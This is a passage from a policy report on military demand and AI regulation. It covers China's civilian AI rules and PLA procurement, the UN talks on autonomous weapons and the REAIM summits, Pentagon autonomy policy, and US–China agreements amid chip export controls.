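Cost also limits what the Pentagon can demand. Filing a report within 72 hours costs a lab very little, so few would give up a contract to avoid it. Protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service could be expensive and slow the lab's researchers. Defence provides so little of the leading labs' revenue that some might prefer to lose the contract.

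## China's civilian AI rules and its military purchasing

Strong military demand for AI does not always weaken civilian AI regulation, as China shows. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want AI for every kind of warfare, and the government encourages private firms and universities to supply it. Yet China has regulated civilian AI services since 2022 and added more rules in 2025 and 2026.

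A government can buy AI for its military and regulate civilian AI at the same time, as China does. Doing both is easy for China because its rules mostly concern what AI services show the public, and have little effect on what the PLA can buy or build.

### What a company must do

China has no general AI law. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and several ministries issue separate rules for particular services. Three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, summarise the main ones:

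| Rule and starting date | Who must comply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or generate content | Register the algorithm and assess its security, if the service can sway public opinion | Let users turn off personal recommendations; don't use their habits to charge them unfair prices |
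| "Deep synthesis", January 2023 | Services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people, and their technical suppliers | Register on the same condition; the service also assesses the security of new products | Label confusing content such as face swaps; get separate consent to edit a person's face or voice |
| Generative AI, August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Check the sources of training data; assess security and register on the same condition | Deal with illegal content and retrain the model to prevent it |
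| Labelling, September 2025 | Generative AI services and the platforms that spread their output | Build in visible labels and hidden identifiers; app stores check for them | Keep labelling the output |
| Ethics review, March 2026 | Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies working on AI | Submit the work to an ethics committee; experts check three high-risk types again | Committees report every year |
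| Human-like AI, July 2026 | AI companions and similar services for the public | Send regulators a security assessment; verify users' ages | Step in if a user threatens self-harm; repeat the assessment at one million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

Companies must register a generative AI service if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation reproduced in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A popular chatbot would probably qualify. Han Kun (2023) explains that companies register through a CAC website, and that under the deep synthesis rules both the supplier of the underlying model and the company that runs the app must register.

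Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds illegal content must also report it to the authorities. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

These duties complicate the race argument because a Chinese company must undergo a security assessment for a chatbot that could sway public opinion, while American developers can decline the federal review of new models.

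The newest rules go beyond content. The Carnegie Endowment saw the draft on human-like AI as a significant expansion into wider social risks, such as addiction to chatbots. Zhao reports in *China's new AI rules* that China also introduced rules or guidance on AI agents in July 2026. An opinion from the Supreme People's Court covers liability for harm caused by generative AI. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that a provider of AI software is liable only if it was at fault, but that the court expects more care from providers as their systems become more autonomous.

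### Military use

The 2023 measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they don't need a military exclusion like the EU's. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A model that a company builds only for the army therefore falls outside the measures, as does one that a bank builds for its own staff. If the army's supplier also sells a chatbot to the public, the measures still apply to the chatbot.

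Two broader laws do mention the armed forces. The *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes an article on AI that the legislature added in October 2025. The law leaves the protection of military networks to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) has a similar provision for military data.

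The ethics review rules could come closer to covering military work, because they apply to research and development as well as finished services. They require a second check for three types of project, including highly autonomous decision systems for safety-critical settings, which could include a university's work on military drones. Xie and colleagues mention no military exception, but secrecy laws might prevent an ordinary ethics committee from reviewing a classified project.

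### Who sells AI to the PLA

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, reversing the emphasis of a 1978 policy under which Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned defence companies to make civilian goods. Xi Jinping has made military-civil fusion central to his plans for the armed forces. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals seem the same. The Decoder reports that subsidies and tax incentives encourage technology firms to adapt civilian products for the military.

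The best public evidence on the results comes from McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They identified the notices by searching for Chinese keywords and using a language model to classify whether each purchase involved AI. When the two methods gave different answers, a person decided.

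The notices named 1,560 winners. The researchers classified the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts:

| Type of supplier | Contracts won | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

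(The first number of contracts is an estimate from the study's averages.)

Among these repeat winners, private companies won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The researchers did not classify the organisations that won a single contract, which received another $148 million. Private companies' share of all the disclosed money could therefore range from 19%, if none of those organisations were private, to 47%, if all of them were.

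"Private" is also a loose label because it relies on what companies report about themselves. The most successful private supplier, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when ownership passed to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the other private suppliers have informal or hidden ties to the state.

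The published contracts show only part of military demand. The dataset has no classified contracts, and about a quarter of the notices list no price. The disclosed total of $535.5 million over two years is tiny compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. In an earlier study, from 2021, CSET judged the PLA's investment in AI to be roughly equal to the US military's.

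Chinese military demand for AI seems to be growing. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20%. CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* examined thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA was seeking AI for all domains of warfare.

The study does not prove that military-civil fusion caused private firms to win this work, and McFaul and colleagues say the policy's role is unclear. China's technology industry was growing quickly anyway, and a young drone company has good commercial reasons to look for military customers.

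### Why the rules and the purchases coexist

China's civilian AI rules and its military purchases often involve different companies. Among the military's top private suppliers, PIESAT analyses satellite data and JOUAV makes drones. Most of the private suppliers are small. The rules on public content matter more to companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, which run popular chatbots.

The PLA uses language models and can adapt them. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that the PLA and the defence industry probably favour models they have tuned for intelligence work. Many leading Chinese models have weights that anyone can download, so the PLA may not need a contract with the developer. Once it has its own version, the rules for the public chatbot no longer restrict how it uses the model.

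The rules also target content much more than dangerous capabilities. Companies must register a chatbot because of its potential to sway public opinion rather than its hacking ability. The amended Cybersecurity Law provides for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but its AI article sets no limits on model capabilities. A rule restricting hacking ability would be a better test of military influence, because the PLA would have an obvious reason to want an exception.

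Party control over information explains much of this focus. The 2023 measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Enforcement follows the same priorities. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (September 2026) reported that regulators had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts in a campaign against false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. The military does not face such limits abroad. According to The Decoder, it is developing systems to identify foreigners' political views and manipulate how adversaries see events.

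However, political control does not explain all of these rules, since voters in a democracy might also demand labels on fake videos and protection for lonely teenagers.

The state's power over companies may also help. Network operators must assist the police and national security agencies, and companies that refuse to hand over data can face fines. These laws would make it much harder for a company to maintain limits on official use of its technology like those Anthropic set. But the duties to assist do not mention the army, and the award notices show that the PLA pays its suppliers and often compares bids. State power may therefore matter less to ordinary military purchasing than to police work.

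Seven civilian bodies issued the 2023 measures, and no military body signed them. One of them, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA. Those universities won 114 of the contracts in the study. Defence interests could therefore have influenced the drafting through the ministry, but there is no public evidence that they did, and no equivalent of the leaked minutes that showed how France fought for the EU's national-security exclusion.

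This secrecy limits what can be concluded from China's case, because the PLA might have stopped stricter proposals before they were published. Chinese companies also have fewer ways to oppose the government openly than American companies, which can fund campaigns against a bill or challenge an official in court. China is a counterexample to the claim that military demand must weaken civilian rules, but it provides little evidence of how often military demand does so in a democracy.

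### Rules that China relaxed

China softened its AI rules most clearly in the 2023 measures. The Library of Congress (2023) notes that the draft required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering any generative AI service. The final version requires one only for services that could sway public opinion. It also calls for "tolerant and cautious" supervision and equal emphasis on development and security.

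Rivalry with the United States probably contributed to the changes. The United States had tightened controls on chip exports the previous October, and Article 6 of the final measures encourages Chinese companies to develop their own chips and algorithms. But the measures do not mention the army's needs, and a government worried only about economic growth might have made the same changes.

The general AI law is also behind schedule. The government planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the legislature said only that it would step up research on AI legislation. Two months later, the government again promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law.

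Delaying a broad AI law fits the government's economic plans. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes a target of bringing AI into 90% of the economy by 2030, which a broad law might slow. But the same plan calls for orderly development, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it is China's first five-year plan to include AI safety. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of existing rules has also intensified this year. Beijing seems willing to postpone a broad law for growth while enforcing narrower ones.

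## UN talks on autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

A treaty on autonomous weapons would limit armies directly, whereas China can regulate chatbots without limiting its army. The influence of military demand should therefore be easiest to see in the UN meetings on autonomous weapons, which began in Geneva in 2014, and in three summits since 2023 on the responsible use of military AI.

The leading military powers have refused binding limits on autonomous weapons at the UN talks in Geneva, and by 2026 neither the United States nor China would sign even a voluntary text at the military AI summits. Military advantage is only one of several reasons for these refusals. There is little evidence that the deadlock has spread to diplomacy on civilian AI, which has its own divisions.

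### A convention that works by consensus

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited by Jurist. One example would be a drone that searches an area for tanks and dives at the first one it recognises.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. New restrictions take the form of protocols, which states join separately. The convention can restrict a weapon before it is common on the battlefield, as the parties did in 1995 when they banned lasers designed to blind people.

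The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The major military powers probably take part because nobody can outvote them, and Japan and South Korea value the forum because those powers are in it.

In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. In other words, the experts were to outline an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. They met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report by consensus on September 4, 2026. A transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, gives the main contents:

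- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- confirmation that the laws of war apply to these weapons
- a requirement for enough human judgement and control to comply with those laws
- measures to reduce risk, including a requirement that people can understand a weapon's likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The United States, Russia and China all accepted this outline, so they can agree with other countries on some of the substance. But reaching consensus meant cutting parts of the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement.

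### Two more years of drafting

The parties then held a review conference from November 16, 2026 until after 4 a.m. on November 21. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

The parties gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

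This is some progress, since the experts will now draft an agreement instead of its elements. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC 2026). A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

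The main positions were:

- The United States preferred voluntary norms. In September, it had asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, and specialised legal and technical subgroups. It also wanted states to share, voluntarily, how they apply the laws of war to these weapons.
- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.
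- China called for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It has supported a ban in principle, but a narrow one. In 2022, it proposed banning weapons that combine several extreme features, such as being impossible to stop once launched. Few armies would want a weapon like that.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol.

Halfway through the conference, campaigners counted 98 states in favor of binding rules. According to Jurist, this figure includes states that were only open to negotiating such rules. Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, does not make this distinction. By September, Automated Decision Research, the campaign's monitoring project, had recorded 130 states that had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. Only 76 had said they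 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

### Ways around the veto

Of those 76 states, 70 are among the convention's 128 parties. Article 8 lets a majority of parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out. The campaign puts the number needed at 65.

The consensus rule is therefore not quite an absolute barrier. But a state that is ready to negotiate with Russia and the United States may not want to start without them. Opponents could also claim a veto at the new conference, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus.

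A second option is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider this. The approach partly worked for landmines in the 1990s. The convention's parties agreed only on limited rules, so a group of governments wrote a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Since 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn, citing the threat from Russia.

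Judging by the landmine treaty, states could probably have begun negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by now without the consensus rule, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably have stayed out. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate, but in September it warned against moving the talks elsewhere because that could deepen divisions.

### Are the laws of war enough?

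The main legal argument in Geneva is over whether autonomous weapons need new law. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles within an area of ten square kilometres over the next two hours. When she launches it, only enemy troops are there. An hour later, villagers flee through the area on tractors, and the drone mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also require commanders to take precautions. Russia and the United States argue that these laws are sufficient (Al-Monitor (2026)). On this view, a commander who cannot trust a drone to tell a tractor from a tank should not launch it, so a new treaty would add nothing.

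Supporters of a treaty reply that governments did not write these laws with automated targeting in mind. The laws do not specify how large an area the drone may search, how long it may search, or whether somebody must be able to call it off. Each army will answer those questions for itself, and Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law.

The United States has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons under presidents with very different views of regulation, so its position seems to be more than an excuse that the Trump administration invented. Under President Biden, a State Department official in Geneva rejected a "legally-binding instrument" and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead, Truthout reported. In 2023, the department said that it was still "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty. The American concern, as Breaking Defense (2023) summarised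 it, was that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving military technology in the countries that obeyed it, while ignoring the dangers of faulty algorithms outside weapons.

The argument that existing law is enough is hard to separate from military interest. Russia made that argument at the September meeting and said in the same statement that autonomous weapons had big advantages. In an earlier paper, it said the talks should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. If existing law settled the matter, a binding text that spelled out its consequences would add few constraints on Russia and the United States. Their resistance to such a text suggests that they value the freedom to interpret the law themselves.

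Military strength does not determine a country's position. France has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, yet its delegation said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument, but did not insist on one. India, which voted against the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, wanted further deliberation and stressed that countries "inhabit different security realities".

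The talks are also under time pressure because armies are already using weapons with growing autonomy in Ukraine and elsewhere. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments." The parties' annual meeting in November 2025 had lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

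### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, with South Korea as its main partner. They take place outside the UN and cover all military uses of AI, not just weapons. No government can veto the closing document, and each can decide whether to endorse it.

| Summit | Closing document | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
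|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits, and the American and Chinese positions at all three, come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

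The first count for A Coruña includes only those of the 85 attending governments that signed at the summit. RSIS counted 40 by late February, and the official list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. Seoul had roughly 60 endorsements, so support fell by about a quarter, rather than the two-fifths calculated from the first count.

The Spanish document contains 20 principles. They include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, thorough testing and staff training, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The document also encourages governments to share information on national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

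Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The drafters had already left out three of the five main recommendations from the summit's expert commission. These were a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help countries with less experience.

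Military interest explains the nuclear omission better than it explains the other two. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. The other two may have more to do with money, since permanent bodies need staff and budgets.

### Why Washington and Beijing declined

China's official account of the A Coruña summit gives no clear reason for its refusal to sign the summit document. Its delegation endorsed human control over weapons and compliance with the laws of war, which resemble principles in that document. The delegation also said that China would continue to introduce AI into its armed forces and wanted the UN to play its "due role".

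Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, was more specific. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Jin wrote that China considered the principles vague and feared they would preserve the West's lead at a time when China was catching up quickly in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it. This explanation comes from a newspaper rather than the government, but it appeals fairly directly to military advantage. Jin also accused the United States of protecting its own lead, a claim that deserves more caution because it comes from a rival's press.

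The closest official American explanation came in November 2025, three months before the summit, when the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation said in its *Explanation of vote* that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and argued that UN control would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

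This does not fully explain the refusal to sign at A Coruña, because the same statement welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN, and the summit offered exactly that. The change in the US vote is more revealing, because the Pentagon also wanted AI in 2024, when the United States still voted for such resolutions and signed the Seoul document. The United States has long opposed a binding treaty, plausibly for military reasons, but its refusal to sign voluntary texts is new and coincides with a change of government. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the vote to Trump's talk of a race for AI dominance and to technology executives' claims that international controls would hinder them.

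Quarrels between the United States and Europe also played a part. Several delegates told Reuters that uncertainty about the alliance had made some countries hesitate to sign. RSIS mentions worries at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn add that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller than at the Seoul summit.

The list of signatories only partly supports this explanation. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 had signed by July, so most allies were willing to act without Washington. Those that had not signed include Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia. They may have wanted to avoid annoying the United States, or to keep their military options open, or both. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine, which also border Russia, did sign. Tension within NATO also cannot explain China's refusal to sign,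 which began at the Seoul summit in 2024.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the choice as a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments want responsible limits, but none wants to limit itself while its adversaries do not. This motive is military, but it differs from wanting to dominate. Such a country might accept limits if it could check that its rivals were keeping to them, but the summit documents provide no way to do this.

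### Rules that armed forces write for themselves

Military institutions have also produced rules on AI, some of them before diplomats did. In 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which it updated in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires that:

- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
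- developers test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an adversary who adapts
- senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The "appropriate" level of human judgement is not fixed and depends on the weapon and the situation.

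The directive still had official support in November 2025, when the American delegation boasted to the UN that the United States was the first country to adopt such a military policy. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers, but the department can still rewrite the directive.

The United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the 2023 Hague summit as a set of voluntary best practices based on Pentagon policies, and more than 50 states eventually joined. Under the declaration, states should review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, reduce unintended bias, train users, test systems throughout their lives, and be able to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also included a provision for human control of decisions to use nuclear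 weapons, but the final text of November 2023 omitted it.

Current American support for the declaration is doubtful. The November 2025 statement praised the directive and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI but did not mention the declaration. Horowitz and Kahn refer to training and other assistance "previously done" under the declaration, and suggest that the REAIM summits take over some of this work. The United States seems to have neglected the declaration without formally leaving it.

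Pentagon thinking may have had a more lasting effect in Geneva. Campaigners and the Red Cross have long demanded "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's directive uses the term "human judgment". The experts' 2026 text uses both "control" and "human judgment", and the American delegation specifically praised those paragraphs. The directive thus appears to have helped shape wording that 128 states can use, although treaty supporters would say that it also helped weaken their term.

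These examples suggest that armed forces can build norms, but mainly ones about reliability, testing and command, which make weapons more useful to the forces that own them. Neither the directive nor the declaration commits the Pentagon to giving up a capability it wanted.

### Has the deadlock spread to civilian AI?

If military demand were the main obstacle to international agreement, countries should find it easier to agree on civilian AI than on military AI. UN votes suggest the opposite:

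| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Committee, November 2025 | Military AI | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| Committee, November 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Committee, November 2026 | Governance of non-military AI | 79 | 57 | 47 |

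The 2023 figures come from a United Nations summary, the November 2025 figures from Klare, and the December figures from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported the last vote, which took place four days after the weapons conference ended.

The comparison is rough because the resolutions are not equally demanding. Governments can easily support a call for more discussion of autonomous weapons, and they might object to a civilian text because of a clause on money or on the UN's role. Still, the European Union opposed the civilian draft even though three of its members, Austria, Belgium and Ireland, were among the leaders of the campaign for a weapons treaty, so reluctance to limit their armies can hardly explain the opposition.

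In February 2026, the United States and China refused to endorse the document from the military AI summit at A Coruña, but both endorsed the declaration from the civilian AI summit at Delhi later that month. Perhaps they were more protective of military AI, or the Delhi text may have required less of them. Trump and Xi have also reached an understanding on human involvement, so the two countries can still agree directly with each other when they stay out of a multilateral text.

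The best evidence of a connection is the United States' explanation of its vote. The resolution concerned only military AI, but the delegation rejected UN control over AI in general and described such control as a threat to both "a critical technology" and American "warfighters". The United States has since opposed the UN's civilian scientific panel as well. It is thus hostile to international control in both fields, but that does not mean this hostility began with the armed forces and spread.

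India told the September meeting that any rules on autonomous weapons should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses of the technology. Software that lets a drone recognise a tractor is useful to farmers as well as soldiers. If the experts drafting an instrument in 2027 and 2028 tried to restrict the development of such software, and not just its use in weapons, commercial AI companies would have a direct reason to take part in the debate in Geneva.

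## US–China agreements on AI and chip export controls

The United States and China both declined to sign the document at the military AI summit in A Coruña, but since 2024 their leaders have reached a few understandings directly with each other on military AI and AI accidents.

None of these understandings requires either country to let the other inspect anything. That fits the theory that arms control is rare because governments fear what inspectors might learn. It also fits a simpler explanation, that promises are easy to make when nobody can check them. US limits on selling AI chips to China have strained relations, but they did not prevent any of the understandings.

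### Inspection and military secrets

Two rivals would often both gain from agreeing to build fewer weapons, since each could spend less without becoming less safe. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that problems with inspection prevent most such agreements. Each government has to see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying, but what inspectors see can also help an enemy plan an attack. If inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than a government can safely show, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even when both want one.

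One case is Iraq in the 1990s, where UN inspectors were looking for banned weapons. Newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not he was hiding weapons. The weakness of the theory is that a government that doesn't want a deal can also complain about spies, and outsiders will struggle to tell a real fear from an excuse.

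The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose mutual restraint in some military use of AI is worth 10 to a government, and being cheated costs it 30. Let q be the chance that its rival cheats without detection. Before the costs of inspection, the agreement is worth:

10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q

The government gains only if q is below 0.25. Better inspection lowers q but exposes more secrets:

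| Inspection | q | Value before inspection costs | Secrets exposed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Occasional visits | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Thorough inspection | 0.1 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| A test that answers one narrow question | 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose an AI agreement with thorough inspections is worth 6 to a government, but the inspections would reveal secrets worth 7. The government would refuse. It would accept if a different test caught cheating equally well and revealed secrets worth less than 6. Both governments have to benefit, so the more secretive one determines whether there is an agreement.

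Military value makes agreement harder because the more an army could gain from AI, the more its rival loses by being cheated. If that loss rose from 30 to 90, the agreement would be worth 10 − 100q, which is zero at q = 0.1 even without any loss from inspection. The secrets that inspection exposes would probably be worth more too.

### Why dual use makes it worse

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They point out that governments have managed to limit some technology even though almost all of it has both civilian and military uses. They think whether limits succeed depends on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and on how deeply the technology is built into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, they see more that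 has nothing to do with the agreement. The prospects for an agreement are therefore worst when a technology has both features.

Military AI seems hard to distinguish from civilian AI, and inspecting it could expose commercial and military secrets. A data centre can train a translation model one month and a targeting model the next, on the same chips. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the training data, the code or the model itself, and might then see a lab's trade secrets and a bank's customer records as well as the army's work. By comparison, a missile silo has one purpose, and a satellite can photograph it.

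Even full access to a model might not show what it would do in a war. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. AI has no equivalent measurements. Researchers are learning to examine a neural network's internal workings to determine what it has learned, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

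A 2025 dispute over Nvidia's chips shows how suspicion of inspection can arise. After American lawmakers proposed that exported AI chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "back door". Nvidia said it did not. Reporting a chip's location is less intrusive than opening a data centre to inspectors, but Beijing still treated it as a possible means of spying. The regulator may also have had an industrial motive, because the government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

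### The chip controls

Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad. Governments can use them to restrain a rival without its consent, so they don't have to inspect its army, though they still have to look for smugglers.

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It gave mainly military reasons, saying that China was using such technology to develop advanced weapons and speed up military planning, as well as to abuse human rights.

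The rule covered every buyer in China, including companies with no military customers. American officials justified the broad ban by arguing that China's policy of military-civil fusion made the distinction between civilian and military buyers unreliable, a difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

Officials also had a broader aim. Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Such a lead has commercial value even without a war.

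| Date | Main change | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits that caught the slower chips Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment; about 140 more entities blacklisted | Tighter |
| January to May 2025 | Biden set worldwide limits on chip exports; Trump withdrew them before companies had to comply | Little change |
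| April to August 2025 | Trump stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them for 15% of the revenue | Tighter, then looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump allowed licensed sales of the faster H200, with 25% going to the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Further limits, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent | Tighter |

The fees of 2025 are hard to explain by military concerns alone, because a 15% payment from Nvidia to the Treasury does not make a chip any less useful to the Chinese army. Supporters of the sales made the strategic argument that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will be slower to build their own, but this argument is at least as much about industrial competition as about war.

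The last change came on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the H200, from Nvidia's second-best tier, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said there was a "paucity of orders" for it because China was trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind. Bessent was defending the administration's policy, so his estimate of the gap deserves some caution.

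### Did the controls hinder talks?

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. The Chinese delegation used the meeting to protest American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office. The chip controls probably contributed, but relations were also poor for other reasons. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

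Export controls put a summit between Trump and Xi at risk in the autumn of 2025. On September 29, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and questioned whether he should meet Xi. The two met in South Korea on October 30, and each government suspended its new export controls for a year.

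That episode is also evidence of leverage, though China had more of it than the United States. Beijing pressured Washington into shelving an export control by threatening to restrict a supply that American factories could not replace.

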